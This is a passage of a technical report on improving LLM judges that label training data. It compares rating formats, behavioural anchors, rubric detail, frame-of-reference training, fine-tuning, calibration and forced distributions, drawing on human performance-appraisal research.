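Gondara and colleagues found no such advantage when they used their five formats to select training data. For each format, they used DeepSeek's verdicts to pick the best response to each prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those, and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to imitate them. Including comparison conditions such as random selection, they trained 66 models. Four other judges then compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated highest. Selected data often beat random data, but no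 format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

This null result weakens the claim that ties always do serious harm. Accepting or rejecting responses left a tie for first place in 78% of prompts, so chance decided most selections, yet the resulting models were not detectably worse. At the 10% level, the sets of examples chosen by two formats overlapped by only 2% on average.

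But the experiment could have missed a difference that matters. It could reliably detect win-rate gaps of about 0.03 to 0.05, and its confidence intervals ruled out only gaps larger than 0.064 to 0.113. Using the better half of the data instead of a random half raised win rate by 0.03 to 0.11, so one format could lose much of that benefit undetected. Models trained on accept-or-reject verdicts scored below those trained on 1–5 ratings in all 12 comparisons. This hints at a small disadvantage for verdicts, although the comparisons shared prompts and models, so the results aren't independent.

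Rating errors also do less harm in imitation training than in preference training. If a judge accepts three responses and the pipeline picks one at random, the model still imitates an acceptable answer. In preference training, the model also learns to avoid the rejected response, so a reversed label trains it to avoid the better one. Gondara and colleagues did not test this.

The comparison of the five formats did not test leniency or halo either. DeepSeek selected the training data in every format, and a judge that rewards style too much would probably do so in all five, so the resulting models would be equally flawed and hard to tell apart. A direct test would start with pairs labelled by experts and train one model on the correct labels. Other models would be trained on copies with known errors, such as random winners for pairs that a lenient judge would score equally, or reversed winners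 for pairs where a halo towards style would change the result. People or automatic checks would have to score the models on accuracy, because a judge with the same halo might reward a model that had learned to write well but make mistakes.

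## Behavioural anchors: describing what each score means

Some rating errors may arise because the scale leaves raters to decide for themselves what a 3 means. A behavioural anchor is a description of concrete conduct attached to a score, which raters can compare with what they see. The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published the classic method for building anchored scales in 1963. They developed it with head nurses, who rated the nurses working under them.

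### How Smith and Kendall built a scale

1. Head nurses listed the qualities that matter in a nurse and described high, acceptable and low performance on each.
2. They supplied specific examples of conduct for each quality. The researchers edited these into expectations, such as what a nurse at that level "could be expected to" do when a patient complains.
3. A second group received the examples without their labels and sorted each one under the quality it seemed to illustrate. The researchers dropped any example that the group did not sort back to its original quality. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because translators check their work in a similar way by translating it back.
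4. Other judges placed each surviving example on a scale from low to high. The researchers dropped examples that the judges placed far apart and printed the rest beside the scale at their average positions.

Collecting the examples takes a lot of work. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes the older critical incident technique, in which observers report exceptionally good and bad conduct on the job. One application to military officers gathered more than 3,000 incidents.

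This invented example applies steps 3 and 4 to chatbot responses, with ten people sorting and five placing.

| Conduct | Sorted under | Placements (1–5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five recipes when asked for four | Instruction-following, 9 of 10 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | Anchor at 3.8 |
| States a wrong medicine dose with full confidence | Truthfulness, 5; honesty, 5 | | Dropped after sorting |
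| Answers a tax question by asking for more details | Helpfulness, 8 of 10 | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | Dropped after placing |

The second row resembles the overlap between truthfulness and honesty in the UltraFeedback prompts. Retranslation would have revealed that overlap before GPT-4 rated anything, so the developers could have revised the criteria.

### Results with human raters

A fair test of anchors must compare scales that use the same criteria with and without them. Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on three kinds of scale: one with behavioural anchors, one with the same criteria and definitions but no anchors, and one based on personal traits. The anchored scale was "somewhat superior" on three of four measures.

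But a review published the same year by Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis found little reason to believe that anchored scales were better than other formats at reducing leniency, keeping criteria independent (the usual test for halo) or making ratings more reliable. Many early comparisons used university staff and students, as *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* points out, and few used managers rating their own employees.

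Memory may be one reason for the disappointing results. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that supervisors turn what they observe into judgments about general traits, such as initiative or maturity, and remember the judgments. A supervisor who later fills in a behavioural scale may be reconstructing conduct from an overall impression. This explanation would not apply to a judge model, which rates with the whole response in its prompt. Anchors could therefore work better for judges than they did for managers, although GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar scores for a factual contradiction even with the full text available.

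### Rewriting a judge rubric

Most judge rubrics describe each level in general terms. Argilla's dataset-building software includes a default five-point scale on which a 3 means "Generally accurate but may contain minor errors or slight deviations" and a 4 means "Near perfect, with minor issues in terms of alignment or confidence". The judge has to decide what makes an error minor and how a minor error differs from a minor issue. The levels also mix accuracy, instruction-following and confidence, so even a careful judge can't tell which should decide the score.

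A behavioural anchor would cover one criterion and name something a response does. If a user asks for five nut-free dinners that each take less than 30 minutes, the anchors for instruction-following might read as follows.

| Score | Behavioural anchor |
|---|---|
| 4 | Lists five suitable dinners but adds a sixth that the user did not ask for |
| 3 | Lists five nut-free dinners, but one takes 45 minutes |
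| 2 | Lists five quick dinners, but one contains walnuts |

The anchor for 3 replaces "slight deviations" with a specific broken instruction. These anchors are drafts, because experts would still have to sort and place them, and they might place the walnut example at 1.

The example also shows why anchors are harder to write for judges than for head nurses. Nurses on a ward face many of the same situations, but a preference dataset may contain requests for recipes, code and legal advice. Anchors about dinner do little to help a judge rate code. Developers could supply several examples from different tasks for each score, or use a separate scale for every prompt, as BiGGen-Bench does.

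Five levels may also be too many for some criteria. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that developers of a language model tried to describe every score on their five-point scales. For some criteria, they found the distinctions too fine even for human experts to apply accurately, so they switched to two scores.

### Whether judges use the descriptions or the numbers

Better descriptions can help only if judges use them. The November 2026 audit *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested whether they do by making 1 the best score instead of 5, then converting the results back to the usual scale. Seven judges rated material from five benchmarks once with the reversed scale and twice with the usual one, to allow for ordinary variation in their ratings.

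Of the five benchmarks, only BiGGen-Bench had a description for every score. The table shows how often six of the judges gave the same score again on that benchmark.

| Judge | Same scale repeated | Scale reversed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 70.0% | 24.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.0% | 84.7% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 86.5% | 81.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.2% | 78.8% | 4.4 |
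| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 85.0% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.8% | 80.0% | 0.8 |

Reversal affected Gemma about three times as much as GPT-5.4, although the two look equally reliable if we consider only the reversed scale. GPT-4o-mini changed 6% of its scores on an ordinary repeat and 30% after reversal. GPT-5-mini's result is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval reaches 10 points.

Across all judges and benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, by more than two percentage points in 30 of them. But the descriptions still determined most of the scores. A judge that ignored them would give the same number on both scales, so its scores would match after conversion only when it gave a 3.

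The six judges lost an average of 8.5 points of agreement on BiGGen-Bench even though its prompt described every score level. They lost 10.1 points on SummEval, where the prompt labelled only the ends of the scale, but this small gap can't be attributed to the descriptions because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. JudgeBench, which has right and wrong answers, produced the smallest differences overall, although it also labels only the ends.

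This fits the audit's results on SummEval, where reversal usually had the least effect on ratings of factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and more on coherence and relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on numbers when they have something definite to check. If so, behavioural anchors might help by making vague criteria checkable. There were exceptions, such as safety ratings on BiGGen-Bench, which changed a lot despite fairly explicit criteria. The researchers say that finding the cause would require rewriting the rubrics while keeping the tasks the same.

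Some of the effect may occur because a scale on which 1 is best is unfamiliar. In a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, two runs with the reversed scale agreed with each other 86.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for two runs with the usual scale. Adjusting for this lower agreement only reduced the difference due to reversal from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

Averaging a normal and a reversed score often improved agreement with human ratings, but averaging any two scores can do that. The researchers compared this mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of 20 tests.

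### Short prompts and full rubrics

If descriptions matter, longer ones might improve ratings. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a short prompt with the full human rubric on nearly 40,000 essays. The short prompt gave only the scale for overall scores, and only the trait names and the scale for separate traits.

When the models gave one overall score, the full rubric improved agreement with human scores for all five. When they scored several traits, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons, the full rubric did better in two, and they tied in one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the five, though newer models have since surpassed it. Each cell gives the short prompt's result first and the full rubric's second.

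| Score | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Average difference from human score | Standard deviation | Human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, school essays | .53 → .60 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Cohesion, English learners | .57 → .41 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Phraseology, English learners | .25 → .13 | −0.74 → −1.07 | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Grammar, English learners | .20 → .16 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.69 |

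For overall scores, the full rubric almost eliminated severity and brought the spread close to that of the human scores. For the English learners' essays in the ELLIPSE collection, it narrowed the spread on all six traits and made the judge more severe on four of them. Describing every level can therefore leave range restriction in place or make it worse. GPT-5 also compressed its scores for clock drawings when every level of the scale was described.

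Part of the improvement in overall scores may have come from the full rubric preventing Llama from giving fractional scores. With the short prompt, only 17.4% of Llama's scores matched the human score exactly, yet its average error was 0.73 points. If all its scores had been whole numbers, the other 82.6% would each have been at least one point off, for an average error of at least 0.83. Llama must therefore have given some fractional scores, although the prompt asked for whole ones.

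Kucia and colleagues think that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. They could test this by giving the judge one trait and its description per call. The wording may also be a cause. The top level for syntax begins "Flexible and effective use", which a judge may read as a standard for native speakers. An anchor quoting the kind of sentence a good learner writes would show the judge what the human raters expected. The study did not test such anchors. Its full rubric added both trait definitions and level descriptions.

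Other studies found that more text brought limited or uneven benefits. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested four older models on 12,100 essays by English learners, using a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version or no rubric. For three of the models, either rubric was better than none, but the long one improved agreement with the experts by less than .01 over the short one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores and agreed less with the experts as the rubric became more detailed. In the ELLIPSE essays, by contrast, extra description made Llama more severe on most traits.

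By contrast, *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports higher agreement when judges used a detailed essay rubric than when they used a generic one. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that added context and examples tended to improve agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. A detailed rubric can have both effects, since it adds context but also gives the judge more to consider at once.

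*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested ten judges and found that more detailed prompts helped mainly when the task was less clear-cut. For toxicity, agreement with human ratings (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from .910 with the shortest prompt to .941 with the longest, but for sentiment it stayed at about .96. The longest prompt added level descriptions, examples and a reasoning procedure, so the comparison doesn't show which addition helped.

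### Changing only the level descriptions

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, came closest to isolating the effect of the level descriptions. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate BiGGen-Bench responses with some of the descriptions removed. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five worked about as well. Removing the criteria altogether lowered GPT-4o's correlation from .67 to .59 and Llama's from .64 to .56, but this also removed the statement of what the judge should assess.

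The result suggests that judges can work out the middle levels from the two ends, at least well enough to rank responses. The middle descriptions may still be useful, because a judge could have become more lenient or compressed its scores without changing the correlation.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary only the presence or concreteness of level descriptions and measure halo, leniency or spread as well as agreement. Researchers could give the same judges three versions of a rubric: one with numbers alone, one with general descriptions and one with behavioural anchors of the same length. They could then measure leniency and compression by comparing the judges' scores with expert scores, and measure halo using responses with one deliberately damaged quality.

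### Who decides what the words mean

Clearer wording can also make judges agree on the wrong standard. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into smaller criteria and found the ones on which five recent judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the judges' conflicting explanations and rewrote those criteria without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

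On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges by .069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while rewriting the others had little effect. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−.007, 95% CI −.037 to .021). On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

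Smith and Kendall also removed ambiguous material, but they had people who knew the job decide what each example showed and how good it was. In Han and Kim's procedure, a language model chose between the possible readings, and nothing ensured that it chose the one the human experts used. Judge models could cheaply propose examples and help sort them, but trusted human raters should decide where each belongs on the scale.

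## Frame-of-reference training: scored examples, fine-tuning and calibration

Even a good behavioural anchor covers only the cases it describes, and each rater has to decide alone how it applies to the rest. Frame-of-reference training uses practice to teach raters to apply the same standard. They study the criteria, score sample performances and compare their scores with those of experts. The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because the usual training, which warned raters about their errors, did not make ratings more accurate.

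### Training that only warned about errors

Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes a version of the older training from 1948, in which a trainer defined halo and leniency and told raters to avoid them. Later workshops added videotapes, practice and feedback on how prone each rater was to the errors. These programmes did reduce the errors. But before 1981 only three published studies had checked accuracy, and Stamoulis reports no improvement in any of them. (Saal and colleagues had read one of the three, from 1975, as showing an apparent gain.)

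In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman had 123 students rate videotaped performances in two jobs. Training reduced halo, more in one job than in the other, but did not improve accuracy. In a study by Bernardin and Pence, accuracy fell after training.

Bernardin and Buckley argued that raters had simply learned to give lower and more varied scores. If an employee deserves a 5 for both punctuality and teamwork, a rater anxious to avoid halo might give a 5 and a 3, which improves the halo statistic but makes the rating less accurate. Bernardin and Buckley proposed instead teaching raters what good, average and poor work looks like in their own organisation, starting with the raters whose standards differed most from everyone else's.

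Pulakos (1983) tested the two approaches on 108 people in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*. Training in the criteria and the scale increased accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but changed neither leniency nor accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those trained only in the criteria and scale.

Telling a judge model not to mix its criteria or score too generously is a short form of error training. It could likewise produce scores that look better distributed but are no more accurate.

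### How the training works

*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) describes a session of about 90 minutes for students who would rate managers on a seven-point anchored scale.

1. The trainer handed out the scale and discussed what each criterion meant.
2. For each criterion, the trainer gave examples of conduct and explained what would earn a 7, a 5 or a 2.
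3. The students watched two videotaped managers and rated them for practice.
4. The group discussed its ratings, and the trainer gave the correct score on each criterion.

The students then rated six other managers, and Pulakos compared their scores with those of experts. The training improved accuracy only for students who had to judge quality. Students who had to count how often each manager did certain things improved only after training in spotting and counting those things. By analogy, a judge model that compares two responses may gain little from examples scored from 1 to 5 and may need examples of compared pairs instead.

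*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, with more than four times as many studies. It concluded that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy, but some kinds of accuracy more than others. A measure of Borman's was among those that improved most. It correlates a rater's scores with experts' scores across the people rated, separately for each criterion. This is encouraging for preference labels, which also depend on relative scores.

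Stamoulis found improvements in all of Cronbach's components except elevation, which matters least for preference labels.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) pooled four earlier studies to identify the sources of differences between ratings. Of the 471 students, 302 had received frame-of-reference training and the rest had attended a general session on assessing performance. All rated the same two videos, one of a manager performing well and one of a manager performing poorly. The table leaves out some small sources of variation.

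| Source of variation in the ratings | Frame-of-reference training | General session |
|---|---|---|
| Which manager the student was rating | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Disagreement about how far apart the managers were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Which criterion the student was rating | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Other disagreement and random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

The trained students distinguished the two managers more clearly, mainly because they gave the weak one lower scores. Both groups rated the strong one about the same. A uniform correction for leniency could not have produced this result, since it would have lowered both managers' scores.

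Training did little to help the students distinguish between the criteria, whose scores correlated at .42 on average in the trained group and .39 in the other. The material may be partly responsible, because the experts had given the weak manager a 2.7 on four of the five criteria, which left few differences to detect. With only two videos, the students could also have been responding to something else about the managers, such as their age. The general session included no practice rating, so practice alone might explain the trained group's advantage.

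In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) set out to separate the effects of practice from those of teaching. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the training content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group.

Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, found that after frame-of-reference training, raters' ideas of good performance moved closer to a reference standard, and that raters with closer ideas rated more accurately. But Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to the training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect.

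### The same steps with a judge model

Each part of the training has a rough counterpart for judges.

| Training for people | Counterpart for a judge model |
|---|---|
| Define the criteria | Put definitions in the prompt |
| Show examples at each level | Put responses with expert scores in the prompt |
| Collect practice ratings | Have the judge rate responses that experts have already scored |
| Give feedback against expert scores | Fine-tune the judge on the expert scores, or show it its own ratings beside them |

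Most judge prompts cover the first row and some cover the second. If McCusker and Hauenstein's result also holds for language models, these steps would make judges more consistent with one another without making them more accurate. Han and Kim found the same when they clarified rubrics without any human scores.

Fine-tuning supplies a kind of practice with feedback. For each response, ordinary supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce

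loss = −log p(expert's score).

Suppose the experts gave a response a 2. A judge that gives that score a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, while one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22 and needs much less correction. A human trainer would also tell the rater that a 5 is a far worse mistake than a 3, and would explain why the response deserved a 2. The judge gets neither kind of feedback from the loss, which is 2.30 whether the judge puts the other 90% on a 3 or on a 5.

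To follow the human method more closely, researchers would have the judge rate some practice responses, then put its ratings, the expert scores and the experts' reasons in the prompt for later responses. To isolate the effect of feedback, they would give a second copy of the judge the same prompt with the judge's ratings removed. The practice responses would have to cover the whole scale, since scores in a prompt can pull later ratings towards them. None of the experiments below gives the judge feedback on practice ratings, so they test only parts of frame-of-reference training.

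### Adding one scored example

An April 2026 study, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added a single scored example to the prompt given to the judge, GPT-5.4. For each of 1,753 test prompts, the judge scored four responses from 1 to 10. It was marked correct only if the best response scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

The example was a good answer to another prompt in the same category, a poor answer, one of each, or an answer from a different category. The table also shows the effect of adding one sentence about what mattered in that category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics.

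| Addition to the prompt | Correct with one score per response | Correct with the average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | Within 0.2 points of 81.5% |
| Poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | Within 0.2 points of 81.5% |
| One sentence of criteria | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Showing both a good and a poor answer did no better than showing the poor answer alone. The examples raised accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is within the baseline's margin of error, and the gains disappeared when eight of the judge's scores were averaged. The sentence of criteria still helped with averaging, which suggests that it provided useful information, while the examples mostly reduced noise.

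This is a weak test of frame-of-reference training because the example's score did not come from an expert. GPT-5.4 had scored it in an earlier call, so the prompt showed the judge its own standard. The measure also could not detect a change in leniency that affected all four responses equally. The 30 example clock drawings in the earlier experiment had human scores, but they barely helped GPT-5 score the worst drawings.

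### Fine-tuning on human ratings

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) made 27 variants of three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) using scored examples, fine-tuning on human ratings, or both. The variants rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of the test questions were in the fine-tuning data.

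The spread column divides the standard deviation of the judges' scores by that of the human scores, so 1 means an equal spread.

| Method | Models | Correlation with human ratings | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | .081 | 0.32 |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 3 | .122 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | .129 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning and preference optimization | 3 | .132 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the training prompts | 1 | .177 | 0.65 |
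| Trained judge with human-scored examples in its prompt | 1 | .184 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning gave the judges' scores almost the same spread as the human ones, which looks like a cure for range restriction. But their correlation with the human ratings stayed very low, so most of the added spread had nothing to do with quality as people saw it. Cronbach's formula for the error that remains after any difference in averages, s² + 1 − 2 · s · r, shows the cost. Here s is the judges' spread, r is the correlation and the human spread is 1:

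no training: 0.32² + 1 − 2 · 0.32 · 0.08 = 1.05

fine-tuning: 1.07² + 1 − 2 · 1.07 · 0.13 = 1.87.

By this rough calculation from averages, the fine-tuned judges ranked answers slightly better but made much larger errors. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have an error of 1.

The gain for preference labels is also small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of .13 would rank two randomly chosen answers the same way as the human ratings about 54% of the time, and one with a correlation of .18 about 56%. Random errors in the human ratings lower both figures. Mukherjee and colleagues can't estimate by how much, because the dataset merges the work of 15 annotators and does not show how well they agreed.

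Fine-tuning also helped some criteria at the expense of others. The correlation for completeness fell from .134 to .079 when preference optimization was added. Only the two methods in the table's last rows, which combined training with scored examples, improved all four criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues tried both only on Sarvam-M, so the comparison with three-model averages is uneven. They also chose each model's best variant at each stage by its correlation, which favors methods with several variants.

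Still, the combination is the closest of these experiments to frame-of-reference training, because the judge was trained on human ratings and also given scored examples when rating. Rescaling the trained judge's scores to match human ones did not reproduce the improvement, so the examples must have changed which answers scored higher.

Other model judges can't easily replace the human raters who supply the standard. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges with three people on a second dataset of 1,182 answers. For linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was .36 between two judges and .36 between two people, but only .21 between a judge and a person. A judge trained on the consensus of other judges could therefore learn a standard that people don't share. The risk was lower for a criterion with checkable requirements, where the correlation was .42 between judges and people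 and .47 between people.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match human scores on a sample, without changing the judge itself. In a later, exploratory part of *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli calibrated the judges on some of the Portuguese ENEM essays and measured their root-mean-square error on others. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight and is expressed in points on the exam's 1,000-point scale.

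| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Average error of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference from the human scores | 10 | 167 |
| The same | 30 | 162 |
| The same | 100 | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment, which can also change the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match each percentile of the judge's scores to the human percentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit a simple offset could give. The straight-line adjustment did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

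Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected judges did worse. Even after the best correction, an error of 154 points remained because the judges and the human graders disagreed about which essays were better, and adjusting the scale cannot resolve that disagreement.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of percentile matching to overfitting, but the method should do about this badly even with unlimited essays. It gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones. With an average correlation of .515, the expected error is then

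180 · √(2 · (1 − .515)) ≈ 177,

while the best possible straight line leaves

180 · √(1 − .515²) ≈ 154.

Both results almost exactly match the audit's findings. Making a judge's scores look like human scores therefore adds error unless the judge also ranks the essays as people do. More human-scored essays would also hardly improve on the straight line.

With a pass mark of 600, this disagreement left about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the mark, even after correction with an offset based on 100 essays. The offset cut the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but another 16% now wrongly passed.

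Shifting or stretching a judge's overall scores leaves its preference labels unchanged, but calibrating each criterion separately can change which response wins. In this invented example, the judge's truthfulness scores are half as far from 3 as they should be, while its clarity scores are correct.

| | Truthfulness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deserved | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B, deserved | 2 | 4 | 3 |
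| A, judge | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, judge | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |

Doubling each truthfulness score's distance from 3 would restore A's win, but it would also double any random error in those scores. Developers should therefore check on separate expert-labelled pairs that the correction increases the number of correct labels.

Calibration also helps when different versions of a judge scored the two responses in a pair. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on 100 essays each reduced the expected gap between them from 133 points to 0.1, although any single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way. To detect such shifts, Sunkavalli suggests having the old and new versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the audit's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

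## Forced distributions and rating several responses together

A forced distribution fixes in advance what share of the people or responses must receive each score, so unlike calibration, it doesn't require a sample of human scores. A supervisor who has to give two of ten employees a 5, six a 3 and two a 1 can't rate everyone leniently or put everyone in the middle. This spreads the scores out but doesn't ensure that the right people get them.

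### Forced distributions in firms

The best-known example is General Electric in the 1980s. *Cut to the Curve* (Bond, 2025) recounts that General Electric ranked 20% of its employees as top performers each year and 70% as average, and fired the other 10%. The company wanted to prevent inflated ratings and motivate people to work harder. *Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential* (Mead and Sibbing, 2012) cites a 2003 estimate that up to a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used some version of the system.

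*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment on how forced distributions affect motivation. Supervisors rated three workers after each round of a tedious counting task, and each rating set the worker's bonus. Supervisors who could rate freely gave one of the two best ratings 82% of the time. Others had to give one worker a good rating, one the middle rating and one a poor rating. Workers under this rule were about 6% to 12% more productive, although the experiment had grouped people of similar ability. The benefit was less clear when workers had first experienced free ratings, and the rule did harm when they could sabotage each other.

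Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated 30 years of firing the lowest-rated employees and hiring replacements. According to a press release on Newswise, the average potential of the workforce rose by about 16% a year for the first two years, by 2% in the sixth year and not at all after the twentieth. The simulation did not cover morale or other side effects.

Mead and Sibbing extended this simulation and generated each rating as

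rating = √R · potential + √(1 − R) · error,

where R is the reliability of the ratings, and potential and error are random numbers with the same spread. With R at .50, the ratings put two randomly chosen employees in the right order 75% of the time. With R at .70, they do so 82% of the time. The simulated firms therefore fired some good employees by mistake, but the workforce still improved because those they fired were weaker on average than their replacements.

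A quota for a judge model is worthwhile only if it makes the ratings more accurate, so neither benefit justifies one. Competition for high scores can't improve a response that is already written, and the simulated gains came from replacing people, not from rating them more accurately. Developers can already discard the lowest-scoring responses in a dataset without telling the judge how many low scores to give.

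Bond describes a multinational company that limited the number of top rankings. Managers often nominated more people than the limit allowed, so executives had to downgrade some of them. The downgraded employees performed about as well as those who kept the top ranking, but they were at least 34% more likely to leave, even though they received larger bonuses. The retention problem doesn't apply to model responses, but when all the responses are good, a quota could create the same kind of false difference between them in preference labels.

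### Evidence for comparative ratings

Raters can compare people without having to meet a quota. Heneman (1986) combined 23 studies of how supervisors' ratings relate to measured results, such as the quantity an employee produced. The corrected correlation was higher when supervisors compared employees with one another than when they rated each one against a fixed scale. The rating format didn't explain all the differences between the studies.

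*Is It All Relative?* (Goffin and Olson, 2011) reports similar evidence from research on personality and social attitudes as well as work. Goffin and Olson argue that people may be better at comparing others than at judging them separately, partly for evolutionary reasons. Language models have no such history, so researchers need to test whether comparison helps them too.

A supervisor who compares ten employees may rank them well without knowing whether the whole team is good or bad, but the ranking is enough to produce preference labels.

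### Chief executives and job applications

Rilke and Sliwka tested both a quota and joint rating with GPT-5-mini. They compared their generic scale ("unsatisfactory" to "outstanding") with a quintile scale, on which each score stood for a fifth of the group. The quintile prompt described this distribution, but the model could still give any score to anyone.

The table shows the scores for chief executives of S&P 500 companies, with one executive per prompt.

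| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scale | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| Quintile scale | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Correct shares on the quintile scale | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The quintile scale spread the scores out mainly at the top. Rilke and Sliwka report that the average rose from 3.41 to 3.57, although giving each score to a fifth of the executives would produce an average of 3. When the model rated five executives per prompt on the quintile scale, the scores varied more, but the average rose again, to 3.68. Only 0.8% of the executives, about four people, received a 1, when about 100 should have.

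The model came much closer to the correct shares with job applications. The model-written applications were for three entry-level jobs, and each application had a quality level drawn at random from 1 to 5. When the model rated five applications per prompt on the quintile scale, about 20% received each score. The next table shows how far, on average, the ratings were from the assigned quality.

| Applications per prompt | Generic scale | Quintile scale |
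|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 points | 0.68 points |
| Three | 0.67 points | 0.68 points |
| Five | 0.51 points | 0.53 points |

Rating five applications together reduced the average error by 31% on the generic scale and 23% on the quintile scale. Across all group sizes, switching from the generic scale to the quintile scale reduced the error by only 0.013 points, which could easily be chance. Telling the model which distribution to aim for therefore made its scores look better without making them noticeably more accurate.

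A judge could give each score to the correct share of applications and still score many of them wrongly. If it gave every group of five one 1, one 2, one 3, one 4 and one 5, 20% of all applications would receive each score. But when quality is random, only about 4% of groups contain exactly one application from each level. A judge that ranked every group perfectly and assigned scores this way would still be wrong by 0.59 points on average. GPT-5-mini's error of 0.53 was slightly smaller, which suggests that its scores also reflected the applications' absolute quality.

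The assigned levels are an imperfect reference because GPT-5-mini may not have written every application at the intended level, and no human rater checked them.

Joint rating lowered the average score for applications but raised it for executives. Rilke and Sliwka conclude that rating people together corrects whichever bias is stronger when the model rates them separately. This fits the applications, whose separate ratings were too high, better than it fits the executives. The executives' ratings became less bunched, but their average on the quintile scale, which was already too high, rose further above 3.

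### Why a judge can't keep to a quota on its own

Suppose a judge has to score 100 responses, one per call, and give each score from 1 to 5 to exactly 20 of them. It can't choose the right score for a response without comparing it with the other 99, which aren't in the prompt. It also needs a count of each score it has already given, but separate calls share no memory. If all 100 responses were excellent, each call could reasonably return a 5, and the judge would have no basis for choosing which 20 should get a 1.

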